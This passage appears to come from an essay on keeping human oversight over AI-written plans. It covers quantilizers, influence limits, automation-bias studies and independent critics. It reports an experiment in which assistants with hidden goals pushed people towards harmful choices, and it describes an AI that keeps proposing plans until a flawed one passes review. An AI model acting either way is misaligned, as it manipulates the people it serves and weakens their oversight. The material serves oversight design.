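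Romer and Rosenthal tested the model on school budgets in Oregon. Districts there needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which was also the fallback if voters refused. A low fallback tended to go with higher spending, as the model predicts. If districts had proposed what the typical voter wanted, the fallback should not have mattered. The evidence is observational, so districts with low fallbacks could have differed in other ways. Districts could also try again after losing a vote, so a refusal was less final than in the model.

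The same thing could happen with an AI that writes plans, even if it has no aims of its own. A company could sell a planning assistant that favours the company's equipment. The town would then pay too much, even if every plan were workable and honestly described.

An AI can also influence how people see the options, beyond the ordinary effects of order and defaults. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. Participants talked with their assistant about several options for financial decisions, such as a purchase, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One assistant tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics.

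| Assistant | Shifted towards harmful options: financial | Shifted towards harmful options: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no clear difference, so an instruction to favour one option was enough. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to let the AI that writes the plans also advise people which to choose.

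*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a much stricter limit. If an AI must prove that its plan is the only correct one, it can only provide that plan or decline to answer. It can then influence the outcome by at most one bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer.

Limiting an AI's influence to one bit conflicts directly with offering alternatives, which depends on there being many acceptable plans. An AI that picks one of 1,000 acceptable plans has about 10 bits of influence, and one that picks five of them to show has about 43. The proposal also allows a looser version that caps this influence at more than one bit.

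A menu of plans can stay within a tight limit if the AI doesn't choose the plans. In an MGA study, the search follows published rules, so another analyst can rerun it to see whether a plan is missing. That check isn't possible when a language model simply writes five plans. Where a mathematical model exists, it would be safer to divide the work as in San Francisco's prototype for school zones, where the language model only translates requests.

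### Whether people can judge what they approve

Human choice is a weak safeguard if people approve whatever the AI suggests. In earlier experiments, people trusted flawed plans about as much as good ones and were barely better than chance at picking the more helpful of two plans. Most participants were not experts, but expertise does not solve the problem.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

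| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Judging a new thirty-year plan is likely to be harder than reading breast scans, which is a familiar task with a known answer.

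Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a person who approves AI plans for years may become less able to tell when one is wrong.

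Independent critics could point people to the problems, but they also raise false alarms, which matter a lot when harmful plans are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and a critic flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. Only nine of the 108 flagged plans are harmful. People who find that 11 out of 12 warnings are mistaken will probably stop reading them.

If a second critic is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 18 plans will get a warning from both, and eight of those will be harmful. These double warnings are accurate enough to be worth reading, but two harmful plans won't get one. A sensible compromise would be to check a plan briefly after a single warning and stop after a double warning.

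An organisation can test how carefully its staff check plans by mixing in some that it knows are bad. If only one in 1,000 of the plans a reviewer sees is harmful, the organisation can learn almost nothing from a long record of approvals about whether the reviewer would notice it. If the organisation plants 20 bad plans and a reviewer catches only 12, that reviewer needs more time, more help or different work. The test works only if the planted faults resemble real ones.

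Ammann would have people examine the specification, using AI tools to help them find awkward cases and hidden assumptions. This is a better use of their time than reviewing every plan. With 40 hours, a reviewer could spend about 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 plans, or all 40 hours on the specification they must all meet. But a mistake in the specification affects every plan, so someone also needs to look at a few complete plans.

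### The right to refuse every option

The radiotherapy doctors could reject every plan, and a council needs the same right. Rejecting all five plans would save the town from the corrosive river, but choosing carefully among them would not.

The right to refuse every plan is worth little if the fallback is terrible, as the Oregon model shows. A town whose water contract ends next week may have to accept a plan it distrusts. It would be in a much stronger position if it had started a year earlier or kept the option of extending the contract. The menu should therefore include a row showing what happens if the council picks nothing.

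Refusing a menu of plans is a weaker safeguard when the AI can easily produce more. Suppose the AI responds to each refusal with five new plans, and the council accepts one from the 20th menu. The council has in effect chosen from 100 plans. If one plan in 1,000 is convincing but has a hidden flaw, the chance that the council has seen at least one such plan is about 10%, compared with 0.5% for a single menu.

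It would be safer to treat a refusal as evidence that something is wrong with the request, the model or the specification. The council should say why it refused, and someone should investigate before asking for more plans. An AI that keeps trying will eventually find a plan that people accept but might not want if they understood it.

### Drawing at random from the acceptable plans

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage from optimizing too strongly. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which describes how often an ordinary, reasonably safe process would produce each action. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction, q, of that distribution instead of taking the best action.

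No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This gives a limit on any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 plans and a computer picks one at random from the best-looking 200, so that q is 0.2. A flaw that affects one plan in 1,000 on average has at most a 0.5% chance of being in the chosen plan, even if it makes the plan look perfect. If the computer always picked the best-looking plan, such a flaw would have a 63% chance of being in it.

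A person who picks the best-looking of five plans also keeps the risk to 0.5%, but that plan would on average look better than 83% of all plans, compared with 90% for a random pick from the top 200. The random pick therefore gives a better result for the same limit on rare flaws, as far as the estimates can be trusted.

A random draw ignores anything people know that is missing from the model. A council might end up with a pumping station beside a school when another acceptable plan would avoid this. The council would also find it hard to explain to residents why a computer chose their water supply plan at random.

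The two methods can be combined. A computer could draw five plans at random from the best-looking 200, and the council could choose one or refuse them all. The chance that the chosen plan has the rare flaw is then at most 2.5%, which is five times as high as with the pure lottery but far below 63%. The council can also use its own knowledge of the town, and the AI doesn't influence which of the 200 plans it sees. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with real planners, though it would be easy to add to an MGA study.

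Taylor's guarantee depends on the base distribution. If half the plans an AI writes are harmful, a random draw from the top fifth could be harmful every time. The guarantee is most useful when the plans come from a source with a good record, such as methods engineers have used for years, and least useful for a new and very capable AI, because nobody yet knows how often its ordinary plans are harmful.
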